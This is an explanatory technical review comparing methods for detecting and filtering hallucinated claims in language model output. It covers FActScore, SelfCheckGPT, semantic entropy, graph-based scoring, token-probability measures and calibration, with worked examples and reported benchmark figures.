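# Detecting and removing hallucinated claims in language model output: heuristic methods and conformal filtering compared

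## What counts as a hallucinated claim, and how is a detector judged?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it produces false sentences as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a statement in the model's output that is false, or that the source it should rest on does not support. Most methods for finding and removing hallucinations are heuristic detectors, which score or flag statements, often usefully, but have no proven bound on their error rate. Conformal filtering uses the same kinds of score but sets the cut-off using labelled examples, which bounds the chance that a false statement remains if certain assumptions hold.

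A claim can count as hallucinated because it is false or because its source does not support it, and a claim can have one fault without the other. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks measure hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) use "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge and "source faithfulness" for support from a supplied or retrieved text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly dates the first Moon landing to 1968. A summary that repeats 1968 is faithful but false, while one that gives 1969 is true but unsupported by the article. A detector that compares the summary with the article will pass the first and flag the second. This suits someone checking a contract summary against the contract, but not someone who needs the correct date of the landing.

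The hallucination rate reported for a leading model depends a good deal on the denominator. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from academic and industry sources, the most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answers 67% correctly. The same configuration scores 43 on the benchmark's index, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as that description suggests, the model gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions. The benchmark's own "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, which gives roughly 73% for the same errors. The very small model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate in the ranking, 1%, because it gives an outright wrong answer to almost none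 of the questions it fails to get right. Declining to answer when in doubt, known as abstention, can make a weak model look very safe.

### From a response to a list of claims

Short factual questions have one answer to check. Longer text needs more machinery, and most methods for it share a pipeline:

1. A program, usually itself a language model, splits the response into claims. A claim is one small, separately checkable statement; papers also say "sub-claim" or "atomic fact".
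2. A scoring method gives each claim a claim score, a number that is higher when the method rates the claim more likely to be true.
3. The developer sets a threshold.
4. The system deletes every claim whose score falls below the threshold and keeps the others. This step is filtering.

The scores may come from repeated sampling, the model's own confidence or outside evidence. Heuristic detectors and conformal filtering can use the same first two steps, but they differ in the third.

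Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave claim-by-claim scoring its familiar form, along with a test task that later work keeps returning to. They sampled 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which adds web search. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft split by InstructGPT. Other annotators then checked the facts against English Wikipedia and marked each one as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. For a response y, the score is

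f(y) = (claims in y that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in y),

and a system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it did not decline. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

Those systems are now outdated, but the reasons for judging individual claims still apply. A ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so judging whole sentences would have meant discarding some supported information or keeping some that was unsupported. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems did worse towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that early facts such as nationality and profession are more common in the training data, and that one error leads to others later in the text.

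FActScore measures precision, not recall, so a response that leaves out most of the important information can still score 100%. In a larger automated comparison, the open models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored near 40%, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 46 facts each and Alpaca's about 17. Ignoring omissions is a bigger problem when evaluating filters, because deleting text is an easy way to remove errors. Evaluations therefore also need to report retention, the share of the original claims that survive filtering.

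### How splitting and labelling go wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can hide an error. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" is false, because she won the physics prize that year and the chemistry prize in 1911. But if the sentence is split into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903", both claims are true, and the mistake of pairing that prize with that year is lost. Splitting can also cause a true claim to be misjudged, because a checker who sees only "he resigned a year later" can't tell who resigned or when.

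Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting text into claims as part of the detector. How small the claims are, how much context each one carries and which statements count as checkable affect both what gets verified and the denominator of the score. Claim-level results from different splitters are not interchangeable, even if the papers use the same formula.

Labels are the other weak point. FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that information in the knowledge source does not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy the assumptions fairly well, but a disputed question in history or medicine would not. Equal weighting is also a limitation, since a misspelt middle name counts as much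 as a wrong cause of death.

Annotators disagree even on biographies. Min and colleagues had two annotators label a tenth of the data, and the pairs agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. They also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" facts to find the cause. In three, the annotator had made a mistake, and in one, Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Five were subjective statements. Seven were judged from a whole page, often because it did not mention something it would have mentioned if it were true. The sample is small and comes from one system, but it shows that "false" in a dataset often means "an annotator did not find it". Mistakes in such labels lower a detector's measured accuracy and skew any threshold fitted to them.

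### What a detector can see

Detectors also differ in how much access they need to the model that generated the text. A black-box detector uses only prompts and outputs, so it works on commercial models that users reach through a paid interface. It usually needs extra computation, such as repeated generation, searches or calls to a second model.

A probability-based detector also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. If the model gives the next word in a sentence about a central bank a 0.6 probability of being "raise", 0.3 of "cut" and 0.1 of "hold", it is less certain than if it gave one word 0.9. Some providers do not expose these probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes two substitutes, which are estimating the probabilities from many samples and running the text through a separate open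 model. The second takes less compute, but it measures the separate model's uncertainty about the text instead of the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

An internal-state detector examines the activations or attention patterns inside the network, often with a small classifier trained on labelled examples. This requires access to a model's internals, though some detectors can use a separate open model instead of the original. Internal states may reveal failures that the text alone does not, but Belikova and Rykov note that these detectors are often tied to one architecture, one layer or even one saved version of the model.

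### Ranking five claims

An accurate overall score is a poor test of any detector, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average but not when individual claims are deleted. Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator, because human checking cost about $4 per biography. For each system, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human FActScore. But labelling facts at random would, on average, call half of them supported, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true 42.5%. One of the estimators that looked up Wikipedia passages missed that figure by 14.1 points, so random labelling beats it on the overall score despite having no ability to find false claims.

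In an invented example, a model writes a short biography containing five claims, A to E. A, B and D are true, and C and E are false. A detector prompts the model for the biography five more times and counts how many of the new versions support each claim.

| Claim | Truth | Score (support in five resamples) |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | 5 |
| B | true | 4 |
| C | false | 1 |
| D | true | 2 |
| E | false | 3 |

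AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well scores separate true claims from false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The three true claims (A, B and D) and two false ones (C and E) make six pairs. A and B both score above C and E. D scores 2, which is above C's 1 but below E's 3. The detector therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

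That is a respectable figure, and yet it leaves the developer with an awkward choice:

| Keep claims scoring at least | Claims kept | False claims kept | True claims lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | C, E | none | 100% |
| 2 | A, B, D, E | E | none | 80% |
| 3 | A, B, E | E | D | 60% |
| 4 | A, B | none | D | 40% |
| 5 | A | none | B, D | 20% |

No cut-off separates the true claims from the false ones perfectly, because any cut-off high enough to delete E also deletes D. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs without identifying which one to use, so a user cannot tell from a published AUROC how many errors will remain once the system is running.

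It also ignores the size of the scores. Dividing each count by five turns them into fractions, and one might read E's 0.6 as a 60% chance of being true. That reading is safe only if the scores are calibrated confidence, meaning stated probabilities that match observed frequencies: of all claims given 80%, about 80% should turn out true. Halving every fraction would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, exactly as before, while making nonsense of the probabilities. (The calibration set in conformal filtering is something else: the labelled prompts and responses on which the threshold is computed.)

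### One error in a response

The remaining choice is what to count as a failure. The error rate per claim is the share of claims that are false, and the error rate per response is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. With the threshold at 2, the invented biography keeps four claims, one of which is false. Its error rate per claim is 25%, but it still counts as a failed response, as it would have without filtering.

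The gap between the share of claims that are true and the share of responses that are entirely true grows with response length. If a response has n claims, each independently true with probability p, the chance that all of them are true is pⁿ. For twenty claims that are each 95% likely to be true, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two in three such responses contain an error. At 35 claims, about the length of a ChatGPT biography in FActScore, the chance is 17%. To make 95% of twenty-claim responses entirely true, each claim would have to be true about 99.7% of the time.

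Real errors are not independent, so the share of responses containing an error can be much lower than independence would predict. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 launch of GPT-5, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim, with an average of 7.7 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, roughly 70% of responses of that length would contain at least one. Part of the gap must arise because the response rate counts only major errors. The rest probably reflects clustering, with several errors in the same response, but the chart does not separate the two effects.

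Developers now report both measures, or only the stricter one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one, on prompts chosen to be difficult. It reports factual error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. The grader is a language model with web access, so these figures themselves depend on an automatic detector. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines its response-level hallucination rate by whether the model makes any error.

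Conformal filtering also uses the per-response test. The user chooses a target error rate, α, which is the highest acceptable probability that a filtered response still contains a false claim. In the invented biography, only thresholds above 3 pass that test. Of these, a threshold of 4 deletes the fewest claims, but it still removes three of the five, including a true one.

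## Does asking the model again reveal what it made up?

The resampling that scored the claims in the invented biography is a consistency check. It relies on how a model picks words, which *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so the choice is close to random. If the model completes each sentence ten times, it should call Messi a footballer nearly every time, but John Smith's job will keep changing. A detail that recurs across samples is therefore more likely to be true than one that varies.

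The check is a black-box method that needs no reference text, but it does need some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable token every time, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues turned the idea into a detector for whole passages. It works in four steps:

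1. The model answers the prompt at temperature 0. This is the response under test.
2. The model answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A comparison method checks each sentence of the response against each of the 20 samples.
4. The detector combines the comparisons into one score per sentence. High scores mean "probably hallucinated", so the scale runs the opposite way to a claim score.

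Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods. The two best use a second model as a judge. One is an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another (papers also call it an NLI model, for natural language inference). It takes a sample Sⁿ and a sentence r, and its raw scores for contradiction (z_c) and entailment (z_e) give

P(contradict | r, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

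The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the samples. The other judge is a language model, which answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, so a sentence that gets 14 "no" and 6 "yes" answers across the 20 samples scores 0.7.

Manakul and colleagues drew 238 subjects, mostly people, from a collection of Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3, a leading model at the time, write a Wikipedia-style test passage about each. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found major inaccuracies in 39.9%, minor inaccuracies in 33.1%, and none in the remaining 27.0%.

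The main measure was AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has no fixed chance level. Random scoring gives an AUC-PR roughly equal to the share of false sentences in the data, which here was 73%.

| Method | What it compares | AUC-PR, false sentences (%) | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
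|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a language model's yes or no on support | 93.4 | 0.78 |
| NLI | an entailment model's probability of contradiction | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Unigram | how rare the sentence's rarest token is across the samples | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| Question answering | whether multiple-choice questions get the same answers from the samples | 84.3 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 0.58 |
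| GPT-3's token probabilities | the sentence's least likely token, with no resampling | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| Random | nothing | 73.0 | none |

The two judge-based variants clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities. The other three did not beat the best probability score at finding false sentences, although two of them tracked the human passage scores better. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test, which left out the passages GPT-3 had invented entirely and in which the detectors had to find only major inaccuracies. The prompt variant's AUC-PR on this test was 53.2%, against 29.7% for random scores. The same judge reached 65.3% when it was given the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, so resampling was a usable but weaker substitute for a source.

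These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a model that got nearly three in four sentences wrong, on a narrow range of subjects.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Variation among sampled short answers can indicate that a model is uncertain, but some of it may only reflect different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore measures variation in meaning.

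Their measure uses entropy, which describes how widely a probability distribution is spread:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the 0.4 belongs to "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model is now far less uncertain. Adding the two Paris answers together gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. This is the semantic entropy.

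To compute it, a system samples several answers and uses an entailment model to group them. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

Take an invented question about the year in which a bridge opened. Out of ten samples, six give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1930. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

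H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give a score of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Each question gets one score, so the answers 1932 and 1930 both have a score of 0.90.

The shares in this example come from counting the answers in each group. Kuhn and colleagues instead added up the probabilities the model had assigned to those answers, which requires access to the probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tried both approaches in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) and found that counting performed about as well, which made the method usable on models that return only text.

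Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage. Ten sampled answers to a TriviaQA question had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the benefit on that dataset came from grouping answers by meaning. The study counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the labels were rough.

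Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six open models and five question sets, including biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. They sampled ten answers per question and used GPT-4 to mark the models' answers. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

The grouping step can go wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others were just "1998". The system put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely invention.

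### Scoring single claims in a long text

To check a biography, Farquhar and colleagues worked backwards from each claim to questions that it might answer. They did this because a biography doesn't answer one specific question that the system could ask again. Regenerating it sentence by sentence doesn't help much either, because a new sentence may describe the person's profession where the old one described their family.

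Suppose a model writes in a biography that a painter was born in Leeds. A language model then writes six questions that this claim could answer, such as "Where was she born?", and the original model answers each of them three times. For each question, the system computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim. The claim's uncertainty score is the average over the six questions.

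Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the resampled answers. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it includes only 45 false claims. The main source of error was the question-writing step, since some questions missed the point of the claim.

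Entropy also ignores whether the claim is in the majority, because it measures only how divided the answers are. If two of the three new answers agree with the claim and one disagrees, the claim and answers form groups of 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the group sizes and entropy are the same.

Frequency scoring avoids this by counting the samples that support the claim. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, write it as

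SC(c) = (number of sampled responses that entail claim c) / N,

where N is the number of samples. In the Leeds example, the claim would score 2/3 in one case and 0 in the other. The five-claim biography used this method without dividing by N, and conformal filtering can use the same score. However, frequency scoring treats silence as disagreement. A true but minor detail, such as a painter's second exhibition, may appear in few of the samples simply because most of them leave it out. Claim D in that biography, which was true but scored only 2 out of 5, could be such a case.

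Jiang and colleagues tried to get more information out of the same samples. They draw a graph with responses on one side and claims on the other, and link each response to the claims it entails. The number of links a claim has, called its degree centrality, is its frequency score before division by N. Other measures of centrality also take the rest of the graph into account.

Closeness centrality worked best in their tests. It is one divided by a node's average distance to every other node, measured in links. In an invented example, three responses yield four claims:

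| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim P | Claim Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Response 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Response 3 | yes | no | no | yes |

P and Q each appear in one response, so frequency scoring gives both 1/3. But P's distances to the six other nodes add up to 15 and Q's to 17, so their closeness scores are 6/15 = 0.40 and 6/17 ≈ 0.35. P ranks higher because its response shares two claims with the others, while Q's shares only one. Closeness scoring relies on the assumption that a response which agrees with the others on most claims is more believable on the rest.

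On two sets of long-form prompts, Jiang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.8% in AUC-PR over existing methods. They chose closeness after comparing several measures, and had no theoretical reason to expect it to perform best. The graph also takes more work to build, because the system must split several responses into claims and merge duplicates. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a comparative study, points out that plain frequency scoring doesn't require splitting the sampled responses.

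*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) breaks text into even more uniform pieces. Each fact is a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model extracts triples from the response and then from each sample, using the same list of names and relations so that the triples match up. One version of the detector counts how many samples contain a given triple. Another asks a language model whether each sample's triples support it, and a third asks whether each sample's original text does.

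Sawczyn and colleagues tested these on the SelfCheckGPT biographies, using GPT-4o to label 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia. Checking facts against the text of the samples gave an AUC-PR of 93.4%, and counting exact matches gave 88.0%. SelfCheckGPT reached 86.2%, but it scores sentences, so each fact took the average score of the sentences containing it. SelfCheckGPT was slightly better at finding false sentences, with 93.6% against 92.5% for the best version of FactSelfCheck. Checking individual facts therefore did little to help find false sentences in these biographies, but it did show which part of a sentence was wrong, which is useful to a system that goes on to correct it.

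A second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, covers a wider range of topics and contains far fewer false sentences. Counting exact matches gave the best AUC-PR on it, 48.5%, and SelfCheckGPT reached 46.9%. Random scoring would get about 22%, so both detectors were well above chance. But the scores above 90% on the GPT-3 biographies are that high in large part because GPT-3 was wrong so often.

### The cost of extra generations

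Consistency checks multiply the computation needed for each response. The prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT generates 20 extra passages and asks a judge to compare each sentence with each of them. Passages in its test had eight sentences on average, so checking one took about 160 calls to the judge. The question-based method of Farquhar and colleagues generates 18 short answers per claim, so a biography with 35 claims needs 630 answers, plus 70 calls to write the questions.

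The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. When Manakul and colleagues cut theirs from 20 to four, the correlation with human passage scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the language-model judge with a small entailment model also reduces computation considerably, with a modest loss of accuracy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples, and reports equal performance with 41% fewer generations on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal states.

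Some newer detectors take more computation because they combine many signals. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) runs a model 28 to 30 times per question, including a rephrased version of the question and an answer with step-by-step reasoning, and feeds the results to a trained classifier. A five-call version kept most of the performance, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.81 for the full version. The labels were based on each answer's similarity to a reference, which can miss small factual errors, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

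### When the model repeats the same mistake

More samples do not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Ten identical answers form one group with p = 1, so their semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 whether they are right or wrong. Frequency scoring gives a perfect score to a false claim that appears in every sample, so no threshold can delete it without deleting everything else.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model might name the correct protein variant in one sample and a different one in the next. They excluded errors that a model repeats consistently, such as popular misconceptions learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025),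 a study of such errors, suggests that misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may cause them, but leaves investigating the causes to future experiments.

Estimates of how often a model repeats the same hallucination differ widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) took ten samples per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. Requiring identical outputs is a strict test, since answers with the same meaning but different wording would also have a semantic entropy of zero.

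Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured the share of hallucinations whose samples all fell into one meaning group. It ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts. The datasets had at most 200 examples each, and the grouping used a similarity score instead of an entailment model. Two summaries that differ in one company name or figure can score as very similar, so the 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated itself. The GPT-5.4 results on the summaries support this reading, because standard semantic entropy did no better than chance there, while a measure that used the same similarities without grouping the answers had an AUROC of 0.75. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, that measure also did no better than chance. Even 39% is a serious gap for a detector that depends on disagreement between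 samples.

Errors can also become more consistent as a response continues. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on claims that a web search had failed to support, in text from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In runs of consecutive false claims, mean entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the initial ones, which they outnumbered by nearly four to one. He attributes this to models continuing from their own text, which makes another false statement a natural continuation of the first.

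The entropy of the follow-on errors, though lower, may still be high enough to flag them. Because the comparison covers only false claims, it does not establish how many of these errors would pass for true claims at a given threshold. The work is also a single-author preprint on fairly small models. Still, it points to a weakness in any method that keeps the earlier text in the prompt when it resamples, as the question-based method of Farquhar and colleagues does. Regenerating the whole response from the original prompt gives the model a chance to avoid the first mistake.

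One proposed remedy, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning*, trains a model on several differently worded answers to each question, in the hope that it will then vary its answers when it is uncertain. This requires the ability to retrain the model. Another remedy is to compare answers from different models, which Pawar and colleagues describe as cross-model disagreement. A second model may not share the first one's error, and the conflict between their answers then exposes it. But if both models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will agree on the wrong answer.

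Other proposals use the model's numerical scores for the repeated answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into token probabilities. It reports an average AUROC improvement of more than 13% in cases where semantic entropy indicated confidence. Pawar and colleagues use token probabilities. Among questions whose samples all fell into one group, their measure of token uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. Yet 21% to 56% of these repeated hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

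## Can a model's own confidence expose its errors?

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a detector based on those probabilities needs no extra generations. Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. Each approach relies on the model's computation differing measurably when the output is wrong. None of them checks the output against an outside source, so they can miss a falsehood that the model learned thoroughly in training.

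### Token probabilities

The simplest claim score is the product of the token probabilities, which is the model's probability of producing that exact wording. Every extra token lowers the product, so long claims score worse than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length. For a claim C with |C| tokens,

perplexity(C) = exp(−(1/|C|) Σ ln P(x_j | x_<j)),

where P(x_j | x_<j) is the probability of the j-th token given all the text before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean less confidence. Length-normalised entropy also takes account of the tokens the model did not choose. It is the average, over all positions in the text, of the entropy of the next-token distribution.

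Averaging over a claim's tokens can hide a doubtful one. If nine tokens have probability 0.99 and one, the year, has probability 0.1, the claim's perplexity is about 1.27, the same as if every token had probability 0.79. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) found that the highest token entropy in a claim was a noticeably better guide to errors than the average.

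A newer score uses both. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first collect token entropies from responses known to be correct. F₀(h) is the share of those entropies that are no higher than h. The score for a new response is

CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy)).

If a response's mean token entropy is higher than 60% of the reference entropies and its maximum is higher than 99% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or about 0.77. High scores suggest hallucination. On eight question sets and ten models, Villani and colleagues report better detection than other methods that use only the token probabilities from one generation, and no statistically detectable difference from methods that sample repeatedly. They also prove bounds on the score's error rates, but the proofs assume that the token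 entropies in a response are independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

A harder problem is that low token probabilities may be unrelated to uncertainty about facts. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and whether its content is right. A model may split probability between giving someone's graduation year and their field of study, or between two synonyms, while having high confidence in all the facts. Only uncertainty about content is relevant to hallucination, but ordinary token probabilities combine all three types.

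Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to isolate it. For each word, the system takes the ten most probable candidates at that position, including the word the model chose. It puts each candidate into the text and uses an entailment model to compare the result with the original. Then

CCP(word) = (probability of candidates that entail the original) / (probability of candidates that entail or contradict it).

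Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) leaves out candidate words that neither entail nor contradict the original, because they would have led to a different kind of claim. In an invented example, a model writes "He was a doctor", and the candidates for the last word are "doctor" (0.35), "physician" (0.25), "lawyer" (0.15) and "father" (0.25). "Physician" means nearly the same as "doctor", so its probability is added to that of "doctor", while "father" is about something else and is left out. CCP is therefore (0.35 + 0.25) / (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.80, compared with a raw probability of 0.35. A claim's score is the product of its words' CCP values, with function words such as "the" counting as 1.

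Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on English biographies of famous people written by four models, using FActScore to label the claims automatically. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.71 on Jais 13B, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of token probabilities. CCP added only 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting claim extraction. On a small sample of 100 claims labeled by humans, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the FActScore checker, which can look up Wikipedia. The checker's labels agreed with the human ones only 77% of the time, so its mistakes also affect the main results. An AUROC near 0.7 means that many false claims still rank above true ones, even after CCP removes most of the noise from wording.

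### Asking the model whether it is right

A model can also judge its own answer in a second step. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to the first option:

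P(True) = P("(A)" | question, proposed answer, true-or-false prompt).

Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. However, the method depended heavily on the prompt. With no worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Listing five sampled answers to the same question also helped on short-answer tasks, though less on long-answer tasks such as writing code.

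P(True) did worse on single claims from smaller chat models. In the biography test, Fadeeva and colleagues measured its AUROCs at only 0.53 to 0.61.

P(True) is a probability, so researchers can also test its calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

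where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap for that bin is 0.2. A low ECE does not make a score useful for filtering. If half of all claims are true, giving every claim a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it has an AUROC of 0.5 and cannot pick out a single false claim.

### Calibration before and after preference training

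*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, on question answering and found that their probabilities were not well calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in their largest models on multiple-choice questions, and calibration generally improved with size. These were base models, trained only to predict text. The result also depended on showing the models the answer options, labelled with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

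Most people use models that have had further training, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the rewarded answer, whether or not the evidence for it is strong. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models appeared very poorly calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found the same general pattern when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, consistent with OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4.

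Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed calibration on three evaluations by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.76. For a true-or-false score such as P(True), the change leaves the AUROC the same.

Tian and colleagues had the model state its confidence as part of its reply, which requires no access to the model's internal probabilities. With one prompt, the model gives its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that it is correct. With another, it gives several guesses with a probability for each, and the system keeps the guess with the highest probability. They compared these methods with a form of frequency scoring, the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5-turbo, where lower is better. SciQ contains science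 exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses, each with a stated probability | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking the model for a single guess and its probability helped a lot on TriviaQA but hardly at all on SciQ. Asking for four guesses helped much more on SciQ, perhaps because the model has to consider alternatives before it gives a number. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not help. The pattern was similar for GPT-4, but results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. Even the best of these prompts left a large error on TruthfulQA, where models are most likely to repeat a misconception confidently.

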